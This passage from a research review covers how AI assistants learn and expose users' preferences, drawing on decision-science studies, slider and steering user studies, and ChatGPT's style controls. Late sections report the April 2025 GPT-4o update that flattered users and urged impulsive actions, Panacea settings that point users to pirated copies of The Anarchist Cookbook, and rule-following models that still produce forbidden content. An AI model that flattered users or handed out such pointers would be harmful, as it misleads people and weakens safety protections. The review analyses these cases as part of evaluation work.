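| Add the person's requests about length, format and similar features | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible general model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 PRISM participants back two years later and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had been tuned to the participant's own earlier ratings and another to everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the individually tuned model did only marginally better than the pooled one. The study did not retest participants' weights. The small gain could mean that people's preferences had changed, that they had been similar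 all along, or that a handful of conversations was too few to learn from.

### Choosing and valuing can give opposite answers

Decision researchers have studied whether people have fixed preferences, often using gambles, whose qualities are easy to measure. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair, then about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

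A student who prefers the safer bet should also ask a higher price for it. But 127 students, or 73%, set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but setting a higher price on the safer one, was rare. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the chance of losing, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

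They also tested whether careless answers alone could explain the pattern. Suppose people truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases and sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing. The frequencies of the four possible combinations of answers then determine p × (1 − p). The first experiment gave a value of 0.295, but p × (1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so this model can't explain the answers. A third experiment used real money, individual instruction and repeated questions, and 11 of the 14 students still made the predicted reversal at least once. In a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same behaviour among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

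The wording of the price question also mattered. In a second experiment, with different students and bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people for the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept to sell it. This removed the large overpricing of the riskier bets and reduced the number of predicted reversals.

In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) tested the role of noise more directly. Their 184 participants repeatedly chose between each bet and various sums of money, so the researchers could infer what the bet was worth to them. They also valued each bet directly with a slider, four times per bet, and chose between the two main bets eight times. The values inferred from choices contradicted the majority of those eight choices for only 13 people, compared with 118 for the slider values. Nearly half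 the sample valued the riskier bet above £12, the most the safer bet could pay, but chose the safer bet all eight times.

Each method gave fairly consistent results. People who used the slider to put a high value on one risky bet tended to do the same for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But for the same risky bet, the correlation between the slider value and the value inferred from choices was only 0.17. A developer who asked users to set a slider twice and got the same answer could therefore wrongly conclude that the slider had captured what those users would choose.

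These results show that people can express one preference when they give a number and another when they choose, even if they take care over both. The results concern prices, so they don't show in which direction a user's stated importance weights would be wrong. They still favour methods that let users judge responses, since choosing a response is closer to what users want from the assistant.

### Weights that ignore the range

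Decision analysts often rescale each quality so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Rescaling the scores means the weights must change too. If the gap between the worst and best options on one quality halves, its weight should halve relative to the others.

Suppose a user gives brevity and helpfulness equal weight when the answers to a question range from 20 to 420 words. The answers to another question range from 20 to 60 words but differ just as much in helpfulness. The range of lengths is a tenth as wide, so the weight on brevity should fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. A user who leaves it at 0.5 would give up a lot of helpfulness to save at most 40 words.

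Most people adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber reported this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), and found a smaller bias when they derived weights by regression than when people stated the ratios between weights directly. Monat reviewed such studies in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009), using an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 when they judged how much a change from the worst option to the best would matter, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs.

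Monat shows the consequences with three cars priced between $15,900 and $16,100. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 on each of fuel economy, performance and style. On a scale that runs from the worst car to the best, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0, although the most expensive costs only slightly more and is better on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the partial adjustment of 0.62, the cheapest still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

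Monat recommends fixing the ends of each scale at values that mean something to the decision maker, regardless of which options are available. A developer could do this for length by labelling a slider in words per answer. Helpfulness has no such unit, so asking users to judge trade-offs between actual responses is probably a safer way to find its weight. Users who try different settings also see how the responses differ, but only for the prompts they try.

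### How many settings to show

A user who tries settings could have too many to choose from. In the best-known experiment on choice overload, Iyengar and Lepper (2000, *When Choice Is Demotivating*) set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. When it held 24 jams, 3% of the people who stopped at it went on to buy one, compared with 30% when it held six. But Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*) combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation between results.

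Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in their meta-analysis *Choice Overload*, concluded that choice overload is more likely when options are complex, when the decision is difficult and when people are unsure of their own preferences. All three may apply to users who don't know their weights and have to read several long answers. A short list is therefore sensible, but this research doesn't establish a maximum number of settings.

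### Noisy answers or constructed preferences

People may have stable weights but give noisy answers, so that asking more questions brings the estimate closer to their true weights. Or they may partly construct their preferences while answering, in which case the result depends partly on the form of the question and the order and range of the options. These two readings of the evidence imply different results when researchers test the same person again.

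| On retest | Fixed weights, noisy answers | Partly constructed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions in the same form | Answers change mainly when the two options are nearly equal in value | Answers may be very consistent, because the same form prompts the same way of judging |
| Many more questions of the same kind | The estimate approaches the user's weights | The estimate settles on a result that partly reflects the procedure |
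| A different form, order or range | Individual answers vary, but the average stays the same | The average shifts in a predictable direction |

Noise alone can't explain the results of the gambling experiments, because changing the form of the question shifted the answers strongly in one direction. But Loomes and Pogrebna also found that 93% of participants showed no clear reversal when both measures came from choices. So a model with fixed preferences and some noise can work well within a single method, and asking more questions should help. It is less safe to assume that weights learned from comparisons will match the ones a user would set on a slider.

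Some changes in procedure have little effect. PRISM's survey presented the qualities in random order, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that an item's position changed its stated importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100. To tell which of the two readings is right for language models, researchers would need the same people to compare responses and set weights, then repeat both tasks with a different range of responses.

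### A change of mind or a change of task

A user can want brevity for facts and detail for code without having changed their mind. To distinguish a preference that depends on the task from one that has changed, a program would have to return to the first task. If the user wants short factual answers on Monday, long explanations of code on Tuesday and short factual answers again on Wednesday, the preference depends on the task. If they want long factual answers on Wednesday, something other than the task has changed.

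Averaging across tasks can give the user the wrong response every time. Suppose a user's weight on helpfulness is 0.3 for factual questions and 0.8 for coding questions, and the possible answers to each have the same scores as A, B and C in the wine-stain example. The user would choose C, the single sentence, for the factual question and A, the full page, for the coding question. A program that assumes a fixed profile, as AMPLe does, might use the average weight of 0.55 and return B both times. Under the user's actual weights, B scores 0.09 lower than C on the factual question and 0.16 lower than A on the coding question.

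In PRISM, the weights varied with the request. An extra standard deviation of length raised a response's score by 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics, and this effect also grew with the length of the prompt. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers, 2.14 points on average, was 1.18 points smaller on controversial topics. Participants generally shared these shifts, so a developer could adjust for them without asking each user. Liu and colleagues' adapter, which predicts weights from the prompt, could learn such patterns.

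When Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for the type of conversation and the length of the prompt, the stable differences in how people weighted response length hardly changed. The weights also varied a lot between each person's conversations, which could come from personal habits for particular tasks, changes of mind or passing moods. About six conversations per person are too few to separate these causes.

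A program could keep separate weights for each kind of task, but it would then have fewer answers to learn each set from. It could reduce this problem by starting every new task from the user's general tendencies and departing from them only when the user's choices didn't fit them.

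## User studies: what happens when people try settings themselves

Zhong and colleagues suggested that users who don't know their preference vector could try several and keep the one they like. The user studies closest to this idea gave people sliders, comparisons and other controls for a chatbot or a writing tool. None used a model like Panacea, whose preference weights divide a fixed total among several objectives. For example, their sliders made recommendations more or less luxurious, or messages more or less formal.

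### Four ways to steer one chatbot

*Activation steering* changes a language model's behaviour as it writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal representation of the text. A slider value multiplies this vector, so a larger value pushes the response further in one direction and a negative value pushes it the opposite way.

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested four interfaces to the same small model with 14 people. Participants looked for a gift, a holiday, a restaurant and some recipes, using a different interface for each task. Each task had one quality to steer, such as budget versus luxury for gifts. Participants first rated their own preference on each quality from 1 to 10, then talked to the chatbot until they were satisfied or five minutes had passed.

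With plain prompting, participants had to describe what they wanted. With the slider, they could choose any value from −100 to 100 and change it during the conversation. The comparison interface showed pairs of responses before the conversation began and moved the setting towards the ones the participant preferred. For example, if the two responses came from settings of −50 and 50 and the participant slightly preferred the second, the program raised the first setting to 0 and showed another pair. After two or three rounds, it fixed the setting halfway between the last two values. The learning interface had no controls. It estimated from each message whether the participant was dissatisfied and in which direction, then adjusted the setting and displayed it.

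| Interface | Participants who liked it best | Average distance of setting from stated preference | Setting in the stated direction | Correlation between responses and stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0 | – | – | 0.11 |
| Slider | 6 | 27.8 | 86% | 0.46 |
| Comparisons | 3 | 41.4 | 86% | 0.59 |
| Learning from conversation | 5 | 50.1 | 57% | 0.26 |

The first column counts how many participants said they would be most likely to use each interface again. None of the 14 favourites was plain prompting, which would happen about 2% of the time if participants had picked at random from the four interfaces. But ratings for satisfaction, control and likelihood of use did not differ significantly between plain prompting and any single steered interface, because participants often rated one steered interface highly and the others lower. Participants' favourites were rated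 higher than plain prompting on satisfaction, but this comparison favours the steered designs because it compares each person's best interface with a single alternative.

The slider came closest to people's stated preferences, at 28 points away on a 200-point scale. If preferences were spread evenly over the scale, a slider left at 0 would be 50 points off on average, so the learning interface did about as well as no adjustment. However, Bo and colleagues measured the slider at the first value each participant chose, not the last, so the 28-point figure cannot show whether trying different settings brought people closer to their stated preference or further from it.

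The slider also had an advantage in this test because setting it was nearly the same task as giving the initial rating. In both, users picked a number between the same two extremes. People can give such numbers consistently even when the numbers don't match what they would choose, as in Loomes and Pogrebna's gambling experiments.

The last column compares the stated preferences with the responses. The researchers estimated what a response expressed by measuring its similarity to Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap and expensive places. The comparison interface did best, although its settings had almost no correlation with the responses (0.04). One participant's comparisons had produced a setting of −75, a strong preference for budget gifts, but the participant then kept asking for luxury ones. So some of the match came from people correcting a bad setting in words. With only 14 people, a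 correlation of 0.46 would not be statistically significant, so the reported significance seems to come from treating every turn of a conversation as separate evidence.

Plain prompting was also a weak baseline. Participants got no help phrasing their requests, and the language model was a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024. A current assistant might have followed their requests better.

### Why people wanted different controls

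In interviews after the tasks, participants disagreed about how much they wanted to steer the chatbot themselves. Those who liked the slider said it let them set one quality and discuss the rest in words. One participant moved it towards luxury and never mentioned price in the conversation. Those who liked the learning interface found it more natural to keep talking and let the chatbot adjust. But others disliked having a program draw conclusions about them. One felt judged, and two wanted to be able to edit what it had learned.

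The comparison interface appealed to people who wanted to set their preferences in advance. One likened it to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking whether lens A or lens B is clearer. Another pointed out that a chatbot may use a word differently than the user does, a problem that comparisons avoid. The same participant found the slider's numbers hard to interpret.

These differences suggest that no single method of finding a setting will please everyone. They also make it harder to choose a method, because the people who prefer to let the program choose would have received the least accurate settings.

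### Adjusting a phrase by degrees

The sliders in *Steerable Chatbots* covered qualities the researchers had prepared in advance. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed Malleable Prompting, which lets users turn phrases from their own prompts into controls. "Funny" can become a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter, and "add a table" an on-off switch.

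For a slider, the program works out how much the phrase changes the probability of each possible next word, then strengthens or weakens that change:

probability of a word ∝ probability without the phrase × (probability with the phrase / probability without it)^λ

The slider sets λ between 0, where the phrase has no effect, and 3. If "funny" doubles the probability of a word, λ = 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.4 and λ = 3 multiplies it by 8, before the program rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The method needs no extra training, and in an automated test it worked better than writing a number into the prompt. Raising the intensity by one step on a seven-point scale raised another model's rating of the trait by an average of 0.61 points with the slider and 0.32 with written numbers, where perfect calibration would give 1.

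Twelve daily users of language models then tried to reproduce target texts, both with the controls and with ordinary prompting. They had 15 minutes with each interface to match three versions of an email or an explanation. Each version had four required properties, such as a formal tone or bullet points. Participants achieved an average of 3.61 properties per version (about 90%) with the controls and 3.31 (about 83%) without them (p = 0.036).

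The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen the targets, as Chen and colleagues did in their test with magazine covers. The result shows that controls can help people who know what they want. One participant said that they had used an ordinary prompt to ask for a shorter text, hoping for half the length, and got a fifth. But sliders also took some learning. Another participant had to try the maximum setting for a quality such as "professional" before they could understand the positions in between.

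### Wishes that people had not put into words

Trying settings would be most useful if it showed people something they wanted but hadn't thought to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool designed for this purpose. The tool generates 30 responses to the user's prompt and finds up to three directions in which the model's internal representations of them vary most. A second model names each direction by comparing responses from its two ends. Each direction has a slider that steers the model along it. For an urgent message asking colleagues to fix a crash, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness.

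Sixteen people revised the same five drafts both with DimSteer's sliders and by typing instructions, and half started with each method. When using DimSteer, they were told to rely on the sliders but could create new ones. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they had wanted to change, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. The median gap between the two ratings was 4 points on a seven-point scale.

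Participants wrote down what they meant to change before they saw the sliders, and these notes show that their discoveries differed in kind. One participant who wanted "more seriousness" recognized formality as what they had meant, so the slider gave them a better word for a wish they already had. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable. When they saw a slider called "dissonance", they said "I couldn't think of how to describe it" and that they liked the slider. A third had not known what to ask for.

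These cases are persuasive, but the ratings probably overstate how often such discoveries happen, because people find it hard to judge in hindsight what they would have thought of themselves. The notes participants wrote in advance could have provided a better measure, but Mallavarapu and Gu report only examples from them, not how often a slider matched something a participant already wanted. Some evidence on human judgement suggests that people partly construct their preferences while choosing, so participants may also have come to want a change because the tool suggested it.

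A program may not need sliders to make useful suggestions. In a smaller test, eight other people saw only the names of the controls that DimSteer had found, alongside names proposed by a commercial chatbot. They rated 81% of DimSteer's controls and 84% of the chatbot's as useful, and 29% of DimSteer's and 17% of the chatbot's as both useful and unexpected. All 12 participants in the Malleable Prompting study also valued a button that added suggested preferences to a short prompt, and one discovered from a menu that they could write for junior or senior scholars. For discovering new preferences, participants rated Malleable Prompting at 6.0 out of 7 and ordinary prompting at 3.1, but the researchers did not measure how much of this difference came from the suggestions.

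Automatic discovery also misses many of the changes users might want. In earlier work on the same technique, eight people listed 245 such changes across 20 prompts, and the two strongest directions for each prompt covered about 44% of them. A user could therefore try every position of every slider and still not find the change they wanted.

### The cost in time and effort

DimSteer made revision quicker and less tiring. The table gives the medians, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

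| Measure | Typing instructions | DimSteer sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants found the sliders less demanding and less frustrating, and all were faster with them. They made more revisions but still saved time because each one took less work. Faster hardware might have saved more time, since generating a new response took about 15 seconds after a slider moved. Four or five moves meant over a minute of waiting, about a third of the time spent on a task.

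People therefore tried only a handful of settings before they were satisfied. This suggests that users may not need to read the responses at all 11 positions of a slider, which is encouraging for the proposal that they try settings themselves. But the drafts were short, and people may have stopped before finding the best setting. Participants in the Malleable Prompting study made many more adjustments per task than DimSteer's did. Given 15 minutes to write something of their own, they changed the controls 309 times in total, or about 26 times each, and nearly nine in ten changes were to sliders. That part of the study had no comparison with ordinary prompting, so it doesn't show whether so many adjustments were worth making.

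Although sliders took less effort, DimSteer's participants split eight to eight between sliders and typing when asked which they would use for their own writing. With only 16 people, the true share who would choose sliders could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Those who preferred typing valued the freedom to say exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both. The full version of DimSteer offers both, so the study may understate its appeal. In the Malleable Prompting study, 8 of 12 participants said that typing alone was often better for simple, well-defined tasks.

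The sliders also sometimes changed qualities other than the ones on their labels. When asked whether each slider changed only the quality it was labeled with, DimSteer's participants gave a median rating of 4.5, close to neutral, which fits the interference between qualities seen in tests on models. Thirteen of the 16 participants used a view that highlighted the changes in the text. Trying a setting includes checking for side effects, which would take longer with a full-page answer than with a short message.

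### Comparing two options or ranking several

People who move a slider choose what to try next, but a program can instead choose the next option and ask the user to judge it, as AMPLe does. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of asking for such judgments, in a study that did not involve language models.

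The program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the value of every option and the uncertainty of each estimate. It doesn't assume that the user judges by a weighted sum. After each answer, the program uses these estimates to add an option that might improve on the best one so far. With pairwise questions, the user compares the new option with the previous winner. With ranking, they insert it into an ordered list. With clustering, they pick one best option and sort the others into a better group and a worse one.

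In simulations, the program found the least valuable options when it asked pairwise questions, because it learned less from each new one. The researchers then collected 50 responses from online workers, who looked for a good job offer based on salary, days at home and length of probation. In one minute, people answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and they found similarly good jobs with all three methods. Answering more pairwise questions seems to have made up for the program learning less from each. Most participants preferred ranking, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. Clustering was the least popular.

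These participants followed the preferences of an assigned character. A second test comes closer to the proposal that users choose for themselves, because two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used their own judgement to look for the best way to control a group of intersections. The researchers had simulated 256 settings of the traffic signals and scored them on 11 objectives, such as delays and queues for different road users. They averaged ten runs of each setting to reduce the effect of chance, then removed every setting that another one dominated, which left 75.

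The two experts stopped when they were satisfied. They looked at 22 and 20 settings with pairwise questions but only 8 and 12 with ranking, and each session took two to six minutes. Both preferred ranking because it made the options easier to compare. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one expert was satisfied with a different setting under each method.

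The test had too few participants, only two, to show which method is better. It does show that someone can search a large set of Pareto-optimal settings in minutes, at least when they know the subject and can read each option as a row of numbers. A chatbot user would have to read a new text for every option, and ranking eight long answers would be much harder than ranking eight rows of numbers.

### When users don't know what help they need

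All these methods assume that people can recognize a better option. This is reasonable for the tone of a message but less so for personal advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which users disagreed about what good advice was. They asked six models to choose between two courses of action, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest, and varied whether the user mentioned being autistic. On social invitations, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% otherwise. The other five models also recommended declining more often when the user mentioned it.

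The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults about such advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, while another thought the same advice made sense. A third valued caution because it might prevent burnout. Sometimes the same person found cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another, so a single saved setting would not have suited even that person.

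Wohn and colleagues suggest using activation steering to build a slider between comfort and challenge, which would let users correct this tendency. But they also warn that a slider could leave the decision to people who may not know what kind of support they want or need. Their concern is not a finding from the study, since no participant tried such a slider. Several participants wanted more control. Two imagined a form or menu for entering information about themselves, and another advised asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers.

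The objection is stronger for advice than for style. People who make a message more formal can see at once whether it suits the occasion. If they read two answers about whether to go on a date, though, they can tell which is more comforting but not which would turn out better for them. Trying more settings would not make that judgement easier.

Removing the slider would not solve the problem, because the model would still lean towards caution or challenge, and the audit shows that one fact about the user can change which way it leans. A program could try to infer what each user needs so that they don't have to decide, but the learning interface in *Steerable Chatbots* chose the right direction only 57% of the time on much simpler matters.

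Showing a cautious and a more encouraging answer side by side might be a reasonable compromise, because users would see the trade-off without having to give a number. An explanation with each answer could help users see which assumptions about them lie behind it, but it could also persuade them to choose an answer that suits them badly. Participants in the interviews often judged the advice more favourably after reading the model's reasons for it. One had expected the reasoning to be condescending but changed their mind on finding that it took the user's comfort into account.

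### Settings off the front, and satisfaction later

Even a user who judges responses well can choose only from what the slider offers. Panacea's training rewards good scores on every objective, but activation steering pushes the text towards a style regardless of the effect on its other qualities. A slider for formality could turn B, the short paragraph about the wine stain, into something like D, which is slightly longer and leaves out a useful step. The user might accept D because it sounds right, without knowing that the model could have written an equally formal answer with the missing step.

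Strong steering can damage the text, so Bo and colleagues limited the slider to a range in which the model still wrote fluently. This prevents the worst failures but doesn't keep the responses on a Pareto front. The DimSteer study measured how successful participants felt and left blind ratings of text quality to future work. In the Malleable Prompting study, one participant used a feature that highlights each control's effect and noticed that two of their instructions conflicted, because emphasizing a work's contributions made the text less factually accurate. Someone who judged only the tone could easily have missed the loss of accuracy.

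The Amsterdam researchers avoided part of this problem by removing the dominated settings first. A developer could similarly use reward models to score a language model's responses from several settings and show only the Pareto-optimal ones.

None of the five papers reports whether people were still satisfied with a chosen setting days or weeks later. In *Steerable Chatbots*, participants expected all three steered interfaces to remember their preferences better than plain prompting would, but the study did not test this. Some doubted that they would want their preferences remembered, since these might change, and one wanted personalization for some purposes but not others. Kirk and colleagues brought people back after two years, but tested models tuned to their earlier ratings rather than settings they had chosen.

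A direct test would have people save a setting and return a few weeks later with new questions. They would then compare unlabelled responses from the saved setting, a neighbouring one and the default. If they no longer preferred the saved setting, their original choice may have reflected the first prompt, the novelty of the slider or a response that happened to be good.

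## Adjustable assistants in use: benefits, harms and limits on choice

Commercial chatbots already let people try several settings and keep one, although the settings are usually named styles instead of weights. Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early example, had modes called Creative, Balanced and Precise. Those names suggest a trade-off, since a user who picks Precise expects to give up some creativity. ChatGPT's controls mostly concern tone, and the trade-off in changing them is less obvious.

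### What ChatGPT users can adjust

As of September 2026, ChatGPT users could keep the default style or choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI's help page describes each style, suggests when to use it and shows ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts in all seven styles, so a user can rule out some without trying them.

Users can also adjust single traits. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji in December 2025. Each can be set to more, less or default. With the seven base styles, these four controls give 567 combinations. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also mentions brevity. Users can write custom instructions too, which OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) recommends for tone, level of detail and areas of focus.

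| Control | What the user chooses | Where a change applies |
|---|---|---|
| Base style | Default or one of six named styles | All chats, including existing ones |
| Characteristics | More, less or default | The current chat and new ones |
| Custom instructions | Free text | Future conversations only |

The differences in the last column affect how easily a user can compare settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT custom instructions* explains that a user can change the base style and repeat a question in the same chat, but has to start a new chat to test a new instruction.

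The controls also affect one another. If ChatGPT has stored a memory that a user likes serious answers, the Quirky style may hardly show, and the user may wrongly conclude that it does little. The chosen style also may not carry over to emails or code that the user asks for. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer who spent a weekend with the controls reported that each change altered the responses immediately. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that the settings differ noticeably, unlike those of some of the research models.

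These controls differ from a preference vector because their levels don't have to sum to one, so a user can raise both warmth and enthusiasm. The levels are also relative to the default. If OpenAI makes the default warmer, "more" warmth may produce a different response than before, just as a fixed weight can select a different response after a developer rescales a score.

### Style and substance

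OpenAI states that the base style changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. This distinction between style and substance is easy to accept for emoji and headings, but the sample answers show that it is less clear for other settings.

The answer to whether ants farm fungi is 37 words long in the Efficient style, 78 in the default and 140 in Professional. The Efficient answer leaves out how the ants weed their crop and protect it from pests, so the user gives up information to save reading time. This is the trade-off between helpfulness and brevity from the wine-stain example. The Professional answer is the longest, although the description of that style mentions only formal and precise language, not length. One example can't show that Professional answers are usually longer, but a user who chose the style for its tone could easily get longer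 answers too.

Style can also change the apparent conclusion. To the question of whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the default answer opens with "Technically… maybe" and the Candid answer opens with "not really". Both mention the animal's dexterity and the obstacles, but someone who reads only the first line would get different advice from each.

The Candid style involves a trade-off between comfort and criticism. OpenAI recommends it for checking plans and drafts, and says it will point out risks and gaps. A user who dislikes hearing about risks may choose a gentler style and miss a helpful warning.

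### When pleasing responses win

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a developer relies on users' quick reactions. OpenAI intended the update to improve the model's default personality, but its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

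OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the relative weights of these signals affect how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

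Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight v and the main signal has weight 1 − v, the frank response has a total score of 0.8 − 0.3v and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4v. The frank response scores higher as long as v is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If v starts at 0.35 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.05, neither change alone is enough to put the flattering response ahead, but together they raise v to 0.45, which is.

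The review before release didn't catch the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than flattery. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user signals and later called the decision "the wrong call".

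Several of the methods described earlier also learn a user's preferences from ratings and comparisons. If a flattering response wins those comparisons, a program like AMPLe will move towards settings that flatter. A user who tries five settings by hand, for a minute each, could also choose a flattering one by mistake.

However, the episode concerned training and release, and none of the affected users had picked a flattering setting. In its accounts, OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly people preferred the new version and says only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. It also made several changes at once, so readers can't tell from the accounts how much the ratings contributed. The episode is therefore good evidence that quick approval can mislead a developer, but only indirect evidence about individuals choosing a setting.

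A style that a user chooses deliberately could turn out better or worse than one introduced by an update. Someone who selects a warmer style knows what they have changed and can change it back, whereas OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. But OpenAI's staff were watching for problems and withdrew the model within days, while a user who enjoys a flattering setting may have no reason to question it.

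After the episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release. The choice of personalities helps users whom a single default doesn't suit, but it doesn't solve the problem of first impressions, because users may choose a personality for the same reasons people liked the April update.

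A developer could instead treat flattery as an objective and limit it at every setting. Panacea's chat tests included sycophancy as one of ten qualities, so a developer could fix its weight at zero. That might not be enough, because training for pleasant or uplifting answers could also teach the model to flatter. The developer would need to score responses for flattery at each setting, including those labeled only by tone.

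### Safety at every setting

A setting that affects safety may harm people other than the user. Zhong and colleagues advise anyone who deploys Panacea to test it thoroughly across preference vectors and to limit the extremely helpful version to certain users or occupations. A chemist might then be able to use a version that the general public can't. The paper also suggests that a model for children could put more weight on harmlessness.

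An example in the appendix to *Panacea* shows why a developer should test settings between the ends of the slider as well as the ends themselves. The prompt was a question about where to find an unedited copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which contains instructions for making explosives and drugs.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, concise) | Response |
|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Declines, because the book describes illegal activities |
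| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Names a file-sharing site and warns about the law |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Mentions that a copy is online but illegal to possess, and points to legal versions |
| (0, 0, 1) | Briefly directs the user to pirate sites |
| (1, 0, 0) | Lists several kinds of source without a legal warning |

The first two settings both put half the weight on harmlessness, but only one produced a refusal. The same weight on harmlessness can therefore lead to different levels of safety, depending on where the rest of the weight goes.

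Someone could choose the setting with all the weight on conciseness just because they like short answers. Since the weights sum to one, this would also set the weight on harmlessness to zero, perhaps without their noticing. A product could avoid this by keeping safety out of the total that users divide among the other qualities.

These are single responses, and another attempt at the same setting might have turned out differently. A proper test would need many prompts at many settings. Testing 1,000 prompts at each of the 126 vectors that Zhong and colleagues used for five objectives would produce 126,000 responses to check. Testing them at each of ChatGPT's 567 combinations of styles and characteristics would produce 567,000.

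### Letting organizations change the safety rules

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, propose a more restricted way to adjust safety. An authorized person, such as a safety expert at a video game company, describes in ordinary language what the model may and may not write. The model's provider reviews the description and changes it if necessary. Employees or customers then use a version of the model that follows the approved rules, without direct access to the adjustable model.

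The rules can be specific. In one example, a game developer allows graphic fights with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. Rules can also be stricter than usual. When a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions forbids alcoholic drinks, the model responds to a request for a story about a bar with a story about a place that serves juice, coffee and tea.

These are permissions and not weights. The training method, CoSAlign, divides risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations, and each set of rules allows some categories and forbids the rest. This gives 256 possible combinations. To create training examples, the researchers gave each response penalty points:

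- 0.1 for each allowed kind of risk it contained
- 1 for not addressing the request
- 3 for each forbidden kind of risk

A useful answer with one allowed risk ranks above a refusal, and a refusal ranks above any answer with a forbidden risk. Unlike in a weighted sum, extra helpfulness can't make up for breaking a rule.

The trained model still sometimes broke rules. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the types of rules that appeared in training. GPT-4o judged whether each response was helpful and whether the rules allowed it.

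| Version | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.217 |
| CoSAlign | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.408 |
| CoSAlign, filtered by the model itself | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.368 |
| CoSAlign, filtered by GPT-4o | 52.0% | 0% | 0.454 |

CoSAlign nearly doubled the share of responses that were helpful and allowed, but it almost tripled the share that were helpful and forbidden. With types of rules it hadn't seen in training, that share was 8.0%. When the model filtered its own responses, it removed some violations but replaced some acceptable answers with refusals. The perfect result in the last row is unrealistic because GPT-4o was both the filter and the judge.

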